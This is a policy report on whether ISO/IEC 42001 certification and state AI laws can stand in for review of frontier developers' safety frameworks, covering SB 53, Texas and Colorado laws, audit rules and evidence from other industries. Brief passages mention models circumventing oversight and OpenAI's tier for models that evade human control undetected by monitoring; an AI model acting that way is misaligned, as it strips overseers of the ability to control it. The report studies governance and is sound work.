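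ISO/IEC 42001 could be very useful to a developer that already has a good safety framework. If the framework is part of the management system and staff skip one of its tests, the standard requires the company to correct the failure and address its cause. The same requirements would apply if the framework were weak.

There is little evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm. *CORTEX* cites studies in logistics and clinical settings that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. Those are mostly benefits to the organisation, and neither setting has much in common with training frontier models.

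The argument about durability is also weaker than it seems, because a duty to set a limit in advance and delay a sale until outsiders have tested the safeguards is a process rule too. ISO/IEC 42001 probably lacks such a duty because, like the AI RMF, it has to suit every kind of organisation. Insurers, who stand to pay for some of the damage, want more specific rules. Trout and colleagues call for prescriptive standards for AI agents and for governments to recognise effective private standards in procurement. Trout, the lead author, works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

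An agency could still use ISO/IEC 42001 to help enforce its own limit. Clause 4.2 requires an organisation to determine the requirements of its interested parties, including a federal customer. If the contract set a maximum for the cyberattack trial and the developer included that maximum in its management system, its internal audits and records would have to cover it. But Clause 4.2 also lets the developer decide which of these requirements its management system will address, so the contract would have to require the developer to include the maximum.

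## What happened when state laws cited these standards

Several states, including California, Texas and Colorado, have referred to AI standards in legislation. California requires large developers to describe how they approach standards. Texas offers a defence to some companies that follow a standard. Colorado passed a more demanding version of that defence, then replaced the whole act before putting it into practice.

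| Law | Standards it cites | What the citation does | Does it cover catastrophic risk? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None by name | Developers must describe how they approach incorporating standards | Yes | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Texas, HB 149 | The latest Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework | Helps a company escape liability for violations it finds itself | Barely | In force since 1 January 2026 |
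| Colorado, SB 24-205 | The latest AI RMF together with ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | Helped a company escape liability for violations it found and cured | No, only discrimination | Replaced from 1 January 2027 by an act that cites no standard |

### California requires a description

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

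A developer would probably satisfy the law by reporting that it had adopted every control in ISO/IEC 42001, or by writing that it had read the AI RMF and borrowed a few ideas, since both statements describe an approach.

The other nine subjects are more useful to someone drafting a contract. They include thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, safeguards based on test results, outside assessments, and a review before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. They also include the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, which AI 800-1 does not address. The list is closer to the contents of a frontier safety framework than any of the three standards is, although the developer still sets its own thresholds.

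The duty to comply gives the description some legal force. Suppose the developer in the running case had written that outsiders would test its safeguards before it released any model that doubled people's success rate in a simulated cyberattack. Skipping that test to make the sale on day 30 would then break state law.

But the same duty gives developers a reason to be vague about standards, because a statement that a standard influenced a company's thinking is much harder to break than a promise to meet particular controls. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

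The law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results no later than the day it deploys a new model. The agency in the running case might therefore learn about the 45 per cent without asking, provided that the developer had treated its hacking trial as part of such an assessment. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

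California's legislature chose this light wording deliberately. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists their removal among the changes made to address opposition. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state an intent "to create more transparency". The weakness of the standards provision therefore reflects what this legislature wanted and isn't evidence of a limit on what citing a standard can achieve.

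In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat developers as compliant if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The section of the law that requires a safety framework does not allow this. The only shortcut it offers is publishing test summaries inside a larger document, such as the report that accompanies a new model.

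### Texas made a standard part of a defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* protects a defendant that discovers its own violation of the act through feedback, through testing, by following state agency guidelines, or through "an internal review process". Only the internal review option requires the defendant to substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI.

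Lawyers disagree about what this means. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance as a safe harbour in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition that applies when a company finds a violation through its own review. The second reading fits the text better, because the first gives the words "an internal review process" no purpose.

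DLA Piper reads the law as protecting a company that followed the profile even if the attorney general found the violation first, while the other reading protects the company only if it found the violation itself. The confusion arises because the legislature put the condition in the middle of a list item. A contract drafter can avoid it by giving the condition its own sentence.

The phrase "substantially complies" is a bigger problem, because none of the profile's 200-odd suggested actions is mandatory and the act doesn't specify how many a company must take, or which. A company that took 150 of them could claim substantial compliance, and so could one that took 40 and argued that the rest didn't apply to its products. The act doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001 but probably allows it as "another" framework. Because the act refers to the profile's "most recent version", NIST can also change the Texas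 defence by editing the profile, without a vote in Texas.

The defence has little to do with catastrophic risk. Most of the act's prohibitions for private companies depend on intent, such as developing AI that "intentionally aims" to encourage crime or violence. The developer in the running case has no such aim, even if criminals would find its model useful. The act also protects a company when somebody else uses its system for a prohibited purpose. The developer would therefore have no liability to defend against, and whether it had followed the profile's advice on cyber misuse would be irrelevant.

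Even where the act applies, the defence may not be worth much to a company. The attorney general must give notice and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. Penalties for a curable violation are between $10,000 and $12,000, so a company is unlikely to build a risk management programme just to avoid them.

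### Colorado required both standards, then dropped them

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. It cited the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in two places, joined by a different conjunction each time.

One provision required deployers, the companies that use such systems, to have a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 *or* another recognised framework. The other, the defence, required a company to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. The company also had to be otherwise in compliance with the latest AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements, or with a framework that the attorney general had designated.

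An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would therefore not have been enough under the main option, because the company would also have had to show compliance with the AI RMF, for which there is no certificate. The company could have argued that ISO/IEC 42001 alone counted as "another" framework, but that argument is weak because the legislature had just listed the two together. The attorney general had the power to make rules about the defence and could have settled the question that way.

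Colorado's defence was still better designed than Texas's. The company had to cure the violation as well as find it, and it bore the burden of proof. A recognised framework that the act didn't list counted only if it was about as strict as the act or the attorney general had designated it. A contract could use the same approach by requiring the contractor to prove that it conforms and by measuring any alternative standard against the contract's own terms.

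None of this would have helped with the sale in the running case. The act covered only discrimination, and it exempted AI systems acquired for the federal government unless they influenced decisions on employment or housing.

The act's start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, but the act never took practical effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, but the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the old law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) described the original act as "never implemented". The new date could also slip, because a legal challenge by xAI was pending, according to Davis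 Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO and drops the defence. Instead, the attorney general must notify a company of a violation and allow 60 days to cure it, if a cure seems possible. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. A company gets the same 60 days whether or not it follows any standard. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 to qualify for the defence never had the chance to use it.

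The repeal is poor evidence against citing standards. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes it to worries about overregulation, which were also reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's delay to its own AI Act. Goodwin mentions no complaint about the quality of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. There is no evidence for the defence either, since no company had to prove its compliance under it.

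### How OpenAI's framework uses the standards

California's SB 53 has at least led developers to publish documents in which they could explain how they use standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), serves as its safety framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

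One way to judge each reference to a standard is to ask whether deleting it would change what OpenAI has to do.

| Part of the May 2026 framework | Standards named | Tied to a threshold, test or decision? | Effect of deleting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF | No; they "inform" the approach | None on what OpenAI must do |
| Risk tiers | None | No | Nothing to delete |
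| Decision to accept a risk and deploy | None | No | Nothing to delete |
| Incident response | None | No | Nothing to delete |
| Security programme | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701, on information security and privacy | To the programme as a whole, but not to a threshold | Readers lose an outside benchmark; the listed protections for model weights remain |

The security reference is the more useful of the two. OpenAI describes its programme as "aligned with" the four standards, which is weaker than promising to conform to them. But it also says that outside evaluations support the programme, so a customer could ask for the evaluation reports. A customer has nothing to request based on the sentence about ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, because OpenAI doesn't identify any clause, control or subcategory that it follows.

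The parts of the framework that could stop a sale cite no standard. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model may give "material technical assistance" with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks that keep them from scaling their operations. The model in the running case could plausibly belong in either tier. Nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI RMF would help OpenAI choose between them.

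OpenAI's own rules would help more. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, it doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. An agency could hold OpenAI to these rules without citing any standard, although OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

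OpenAI responded to a general reference to standards with one sentence, but it responded in much more detail to the specific items on California's list. SB 53 requires developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI uses nearly the same words to explain when its framework covers internal models, and it spends a page setting out three tiers for loss of control. The tier for the most capable models describes those that can evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and SB 53 may not be the only reason for the detail, since OpenAI also wrote the document for the EU's code.

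This is one company's document, and another developer may have tied a standard to a real decision. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Its plan describes how it evaluates models for risks that include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is stronger evidence of a link to that standard than a sentence in a framework, at least for what the certificate covers.

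Anthropic and OpenAI now keep two documents each. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that may go further. OpenAI likewise keeps its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices beyond what the law requires. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, and to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing that framework. A federal contract should identify the document it means by title and date, because a developer required only to follow "its safety framework" could choose the less demanding one.

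### Asking for more than a description

Some critics wanted the law to set a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and prohibited releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to start a formal process for setting standards, based on industry best practices, and then hold companies to those standards. This would fix the main weakness of SB 53's standards provision, but someone would first have to write a standard with the missing thresholds.

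*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and concludes that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. State law is therefore a better guide to what legislatures will accept than to how much citing a standard could achieve. An agency can set contract terms without a legislative majority, but it needs a supplier willing to sign.

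A contract could start from California's wording and require evidence as well as a description. A developer would have to list the provisions it has adopted from each standard it claims to use, identify the part of its framework that implements each provision, and supply the resulting records. A developer whose framework contained only a sentence like OpenAI's would have nothing to list.

The developer in the running case might list Measure 2.6 of the AI RMF, which requires that the remaining risk not exceed the developer's own tolerance. It would then have to show the agency that its tolerance was a 50 per cent success rate, the date it adopted that figure, and that its model had reached 45 per cent. California's requirement to describe an approach to standards would not by itself make the developer disclose any of those facts.

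## How to read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose the developer in the running case answers the agency's questions about its safety framework by sending its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is evidence that auditors found the company's management system conformed to the standard, within a stated scope. Its value as evidence about the model on sale depends on who the auditors were, what they examined and when.

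### Who approves the auditors

Accreditation bodies, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), approve certification bodies, or certifiers. Many accreditation bodies belong to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). According to the *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, certificates from AWS's certifier, Schellman, are valid in every country with an IAF member because ANAB, which accredited Schellman, belongs to the IAF.

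The company pays its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that two standards are meant to limit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of all kinds of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces clauses from both. A certification body can't advise its client on AI, information security or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits. The people who did the audit can't decide whether to grant the certificate. But a client that finds its certifier too strict can still switch to another.

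Certifiers also need insurance or something equivalent, in proportion to the client's revenue. This covers failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability, so it probably wouldn't compensate a hospital if criminals used the client's model to attack it.

### Two audits and a three-year cycle

A first certification takes two audits. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that the standard requires, learn how the company designed its management system, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. This visit usually lasts two days, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certifier. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of the records.

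If the company fails a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, naming the requirement and the evidence. A nonconformity is major if it affects whether the management system can achieve its intended results. Before granting the certificate, the certifier needs only an acceptable plan to correct each minor nonconformity, but it must verify that each major one has been corrected. If it can't verify this within six months of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

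Suppose the developer's procedures require outsiders to try to bypass its filter for hacking requests before every release, and staff skipped this test for one model. An auditor whose sample included that release would record a nonconformity. If staff had instead followed procedures that set a very lenient limit for release, the auditor would have no skipped step to record.

An auditor might also come across the 45 per cent result and be alarmed. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, an audit leader who sees signs of an immediate and significant risk reports it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. The rules don't require anyone to tell the client's customers.

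The certificate lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, with the first within 12 months of the decision to certify, and a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit needn't cover the whole system, but it always includes the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, and what it did about earlier nonconformities. The certifier must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails the requirements, or refuses surveillance or recertification audits.

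A frontier developer can change a lot between two audits. Anthropic, for example, went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under five months. A certified company must promptly tell its certifier about major changes to its management system. The rules list examples such as new owners, new managers and a different scope of operations, but not a more capable model, so the certifier might not hear about one until the next audit.

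### How many days the auditors spend

ISO/IEC 42006 has a mandatory annex on audit time. In the final draft from ISO (2025), the calculation starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, not the company's whole workforce. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, by the audit firm Sensiba, gives figures that it attributes to the standard.

| People involved in AI | Auditor days, company that only uses AI | Auditor days, AI producer | Auditor days, company with several roles |
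|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 46–65 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

Sensiba says an AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products that use AI. An audit of a developer with 150 people in scope and several roles would take 17.5 auditor days, including time to write the report, or about nine working days for a team of two. Surveillance audits take about a third as long, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, which would be about six auditor days here.

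Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, and a large frontier developer may well have more than that in scope. But audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. From the table's smallest group to its largest, the number of people rises more than 17-fold, while the audit time for a company with several roles less than triples. Seventeen days is probably enough to check whether a company keeps the records it claims to keep, but not to repeat a cyberattack trial with 400 participants, which isn't the auditors' job.

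The calculation also gives companies an incentive to narrow the scope of the management system. Leaving out research staff lowers the headcount, which makes the audit shorter and cheaper.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, first published in July 2025, requires each auditor to have a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of experience with AI. Each auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing other management systems. The audit team as a whole must know every control in Annex A and understand risk management, impact assessment, data quality and bias.

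These rules should prevent a team with no AI experience from certifying an AI company. They contain nothing about uplift trials, tests for dangerous capabilities or attempts to get past a model's safeguards. An auditor could meet all of them and still not notice that a trial with 20 people in each group was too small. The certifier can add a technical expert to the team, but the expert must work alongside an auditor and can't act as one. An agency could ask whether the team had an expert and in what subject.

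Team leaders normally need to have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Until the end of 2027, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can count instead.

ISO/IEC 42006 also limits how narrow a scope can be. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system", and that the company's risk assessment covers connections to anything outside that scope. A certifier applying this rule would have good reason to object if a developer put only its government sales team in scope, because training is a significant process for the model being sold.

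Under another provision, the client tells the certifier before the audit which records, such as source code, are too sensitive to show the auditors. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without them. A frontier developer might well withhold the results of its tests for biological weapons risks for this reason, and the certificate wouldn't necessarily mention it.

### Certificates from before July 2025

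Several of the best-known certificates predate the final text of ISO/IEC 42006. That doesn't make them invalid, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 already applied and some certifiers worked from a draft of ISO/IEC 42006. The IAF (2025) reports that Canada's accreditation body used the draft to accredit its first certifier for AI management systems, then began moving that certifier to the published version. ANAB now lists ISO/IEC 42006:2025 among the requirements for the certifiers it accredits.

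A certificate issued in early 2025 may therefore be based on a first audit under the general rules and a later surveillance audit under the stricter ones. The original issue date doesn't show which rules applied at the latest audit, so the agency has to ask the certifier.

### Six checks, in order

1. Who accredited the issuer? The certificate should carry an accreditation body's mark, and the agency can confirm with that body that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. A press release from the British certifier BSI, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warns of a "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI has an interest in the warning because it sells accredited audits, but nothing in the standard stops an unaccredited firm from issuing a certificate. A claim that the issuer is "ISO-accredited", as Microsoft describes the certifier for one of its certificates,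 doesn't answer the question, because ISO accredits nobody.

2. Which legal entity, sites, products and life-cycle stages are in scope? The certificate must identify the company, its locations and the activities, products or services covered. A parent company's certificate may not cover the subsidiary that signs the contract. A supplier's certificate doesn't extend to its customers either, as AWS tells its own. The same caution applies if an agency buys a model through somebody else's cloud service, because the cloud company's certificate won't cover how the developer trained the model.

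3. Which role does the company claim? A company certified only as a user of AI had an audit of how it uses AI systems, perhaps ones that another company built. For a frontier developer, the certificate or the audit report should show that the auditors treated it as a producer or developer, and also as a provider if it sells access to its models.

4. Which controls did it exclude? The certificate won't show this, but under ISO/IEC 42006 it must state the version of the Statement of Applicability on which it rests. The agency can ask for that version and compare the numbers. The certifier may also have audited controls beyond Annex A, which is where a developer's own rules on dangerous capabilities might appear.

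5. Does the scope cover training, internal use and unreleased models? A scope such as "provision of an AI assistant to business customers" leaves this unclear. Even a certifier that insisted on including the assistant's training might accept the exclusion of a newer model that only the company's own engineers use, because that is a different AI system.

6. When did the certificate start, when does it expire, and when was the last audit? A "certified since" date shows only when the company first qualified. Certifiers may keep the original date on a certificate that lapsed for a time, provided that they also show when the current cycle started and when it ends.

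The agency can check the copy it receives with the certifier. On request, the certifier must confirm the certificate's status and scope, the standard it refers to, and the client's name, city and country. The certifier can restrict this information at the client's request in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons.

### What the large AI companies have published

AWS, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft announced their first certificates within five months of each other. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, Google on 18 December (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*), Anthropic on 13 January 2025, and Microsoft in March (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI's claim appears on a general web page, *Security & privacy*. The table gives details from these pages and the companies' other compliance pages.

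| Company | Certifier and its accreditation body | Stated scope | Dates given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Schellman, ANAB | None in the announcement | Announced January 2025 |
| AWS | Schellman, ANAB | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe when first certified | November 2024; surveillance audit November 2025 |
| Google | Not named | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Announced December 2024 |
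| Microsoft | Mastermind, International Accreditation Service | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; a separate certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | March 2025 for Copilot |
| OpenAI | Not named | Consumer and business AI products and models | None |

On the usual cycle, the four dated certificates will expire between about November 2027 and March 2028. All four would therefore expire during a two-year agency contract signed at the start of 2027.

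Anthropic names its certifier and accreditation body, so its certificate passes the first check. Its scope is harder to establish. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and refers questions about consumer products elsewhere. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), created or renewed in October 2025, gives no scope, certifier or expiry date. Anthropic offers the certificate through its Trust Center, and a drafter should read the scope there.

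Anthropic's announcement also describes the certification as building on earlier safety work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy. That description doesn't establish whether the policy is part of the certified management system. If it is, the auditors had reason to check whether staff followed it; otherwise, they could have certified the company without reading it.

OpenAI claims the widest scope and gives the least evidence. Its page covers models as well as products and names OpenAI's roles as AI producer and AI provider, which suggests that development is in scope. But OpenAI writes that it maintains "certifications" for information security and an "AI Management System" for AI, and a company can maintain such a system without a certificate. The page also has a badge that reads "ISO 42001 Certified". OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a product-by-product table from July,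 and the introduction to its *Trust Portal* both list four other ISO certifications but not this one. OpenAI may not have updated those pages, but an agency should see the certificate before relying on the badge. It should also ask whether the scope includes models that OpenAI uses only internally, since these may not count as "consumer and business" models.

Google's *ISO/IEC 42001* page loosely describes its three listed products as "certified". Auditors certify a management system, and the rules forbid clients from implying that a certifier has approved a product. The page doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. A drafter can look up the certificate on IAF CertSearch, a public register, to check whether its scope includes Google DeepMind.

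The Microsoft and AWS certificates cover named services, which makes them easy to match to a purchase. But a list of services doesn't show whether the research behind a future model is in scope. AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, which is good evidence that it maintained its management system for a year. A surveillance audit doesn't measure how dangerous any model on Bedrock might be, so the result is weak evidence about that.

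### What stays confidential

The documents that would answer most of these questions are usually private. They include the Statement of Applicability, the audit report, records of any nonconformities and the developer's criteria for acceptable risk. Under the rules in the NABCB checklist, the certifier must keep almost everything it learns confidential and needs the developer's written consent to show it to a third party. Even a federal agency can't normally get the audit report from the certifier without that consent.

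Companies can choose to share more than the certificate. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* directs readers to both the certificate and the audit report for Microsoft 365 Copilot on its Service Trust Portal, so at least one large company considers the report safe to show customers. OpenAI's portal lists a document called "ISO SoA", presumably a Statement of Applicability, but doesn't identify the standard, so the document could just as easily belong to one of the company's information security certificates.

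An audit report would show the agency which units the auditors visited, which requirements the company failed and how it responded. It must also carry a disclaimer that the auditors worked from a sample. Some certifiers put a broader disclaimer on the certificate itself. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google under ISO 9001, the quality management standard, disclaims in small print "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation to that standard.

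## Whether certification can replace review of a developer's safety framework

An agency that has checked a certificate's issuer, scope and dates might reasonably question the need for further review. Reviewing a frontier safety framework requires people who understand uplift trials and red-teaming, and most agencies have few or none. Accepting the certificate would let the agency complete the purchase.

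### The case for accepting the certificate

Without a certificate to rely on, an agency may get no expert review at all. A contracting officer might skim the developer's policy and approve it because it looks thorough, or reject a model because 45 per cent sounds high. Accredited certifiers are already working, and certification holds every bidder to the same standard.

Even supporters of deeper audits accept much of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that the kind of audit they want did not exist at the end of 2025. They also doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire and retain specialists and to keep up with the companies.

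A certificate also works across borders. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and observes that governments have struggled to produce an alternative. A developer that sells to 20 governments could otherwise face 20 reviews with different demands.

Certifiers also return every year. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of frontier AI happen once, and companies often update their systems without having them reassessed.

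Another argument for certificates is that each additional reviewer could leak a developer's secrets. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer that shows its biological weapons tests to one certifier exposes them to fewer people than one that shows them to a dozen agencies.

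These are strong arguments if the certifier examined what the agency needs to know.

### Three things a reviewer may want to know

A reviewer may want to know whether the developer has a process for managing severe risks, whether it follows its own safety framework, and whether that framework is adequate for catastrophic risk. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough.

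| Question | Value of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer have a process? | Good, within the certificate's scope | It has a written limit, and a manager accepted the remaining risk |
| Does it follow its own framework? | Some, if the framework is part of the certified system and the auditors sampled the right records | The auditors may not have checked whether outsiders tested the filter on hacking requests |
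| Is the framework adequate for catastrophic risk? | Almost none | Nobody outside the company has judged whether a limit of 50 per cent is safe |

The last row matters most to an agency worried about catastrophic risk. The two developers that reached opposite decisions from the same trial result could both have certificates from the same certifier, with the same scope and no nonconformities. An agency that looked only at certificates would have no reason to prefer the cautious developer.

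Legal and technical writers interpret the certificate the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as evidence of a documented and audited process, not as evidence that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. CEPA, which is more favorable to certification, also notes that a certificate doesn't rule out misuse of Anthropic's Claude.

A supporter of replacing review with certification could reply that companies with good processes tend to get good results, so a certificate might be useful indirect evidence of safety. Other industries have decades of experience with this idea.

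### Whether certification changes what companies do

ISO/IEC 42001 has much the same structure as two older management system standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on environmental management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

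The evidence on ISO 14001 is closer to the question of public safety. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. They found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for each facility's past emissions and compliance record.

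Neither study randomly assigned companies to certification, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that applies. The pollution result is still reasonable evidence that a management system can reduce harm to outsiders. But those facilities already had legal limits on their emissions, which everyone knew how to measure. A frontier developer has no legal limit on how much its model may help a hacker, and catastrophes are too rare to compare their rates at certified and uncertified companies.

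Some companies get certified and change very little. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations and found that they had often adopted the standard ceremonially, with documents only loosely connected to daily work. Nine case studies are too few to establish how common this is, but they show how a standard that improves the average company can leave some certified companies unchanged.

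The average across companies would matter to a government deciding whether to encourage certification, but an agency buying a particular model needs to know which of the two sorts of company it is dealing with. The certificate doesn't show this, because it looks the same for both.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even a well-designed standard depends on auditors reporting what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors did so in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions.

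Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their approval every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their approval for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the average fee was less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and randomly put half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

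- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

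A developer seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification chooses and pays its certifier, which is the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues removed in their experiment. They name ISO 14001 certification as another market that works this way. Their result is good evidence that rules on auditors' qualifications and rotation aren't enough when the auditor depends on the client for business.

The 29 per cent figure itself doesn't apply to AI certification, because Gujarat's regulator barely supervised its auditors, whereas accreditation bodies check certifiers regularly and a large certifier has a reputation to protect. The experiment also made its four changes together, so it can't show which of them an AI audit most needs.

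Repeat checks would also be hard to apply to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The technicians in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the readings, but a second auditor would mostly repeat a judgment about whether documents meet a general requirement. Repeat checks would work much better for the developer's cyberattack trial, because a second team could rerun some of the tasks and see whether it also got about 45 per cent.

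### The PIP breast implant fraud

Auditors who report honestly can still miss a danger that their job doesn't require them to look for. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants and sold them across Europe. EU law required an approved private body to inspect PIP's quality system and design file, and the company hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, describe how the managers kept the purchases out of the company's books and falsified invoices. TÜV assessed the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and passed PIP each time. TÜV never physically inspected the implants or audited PIP's business records.

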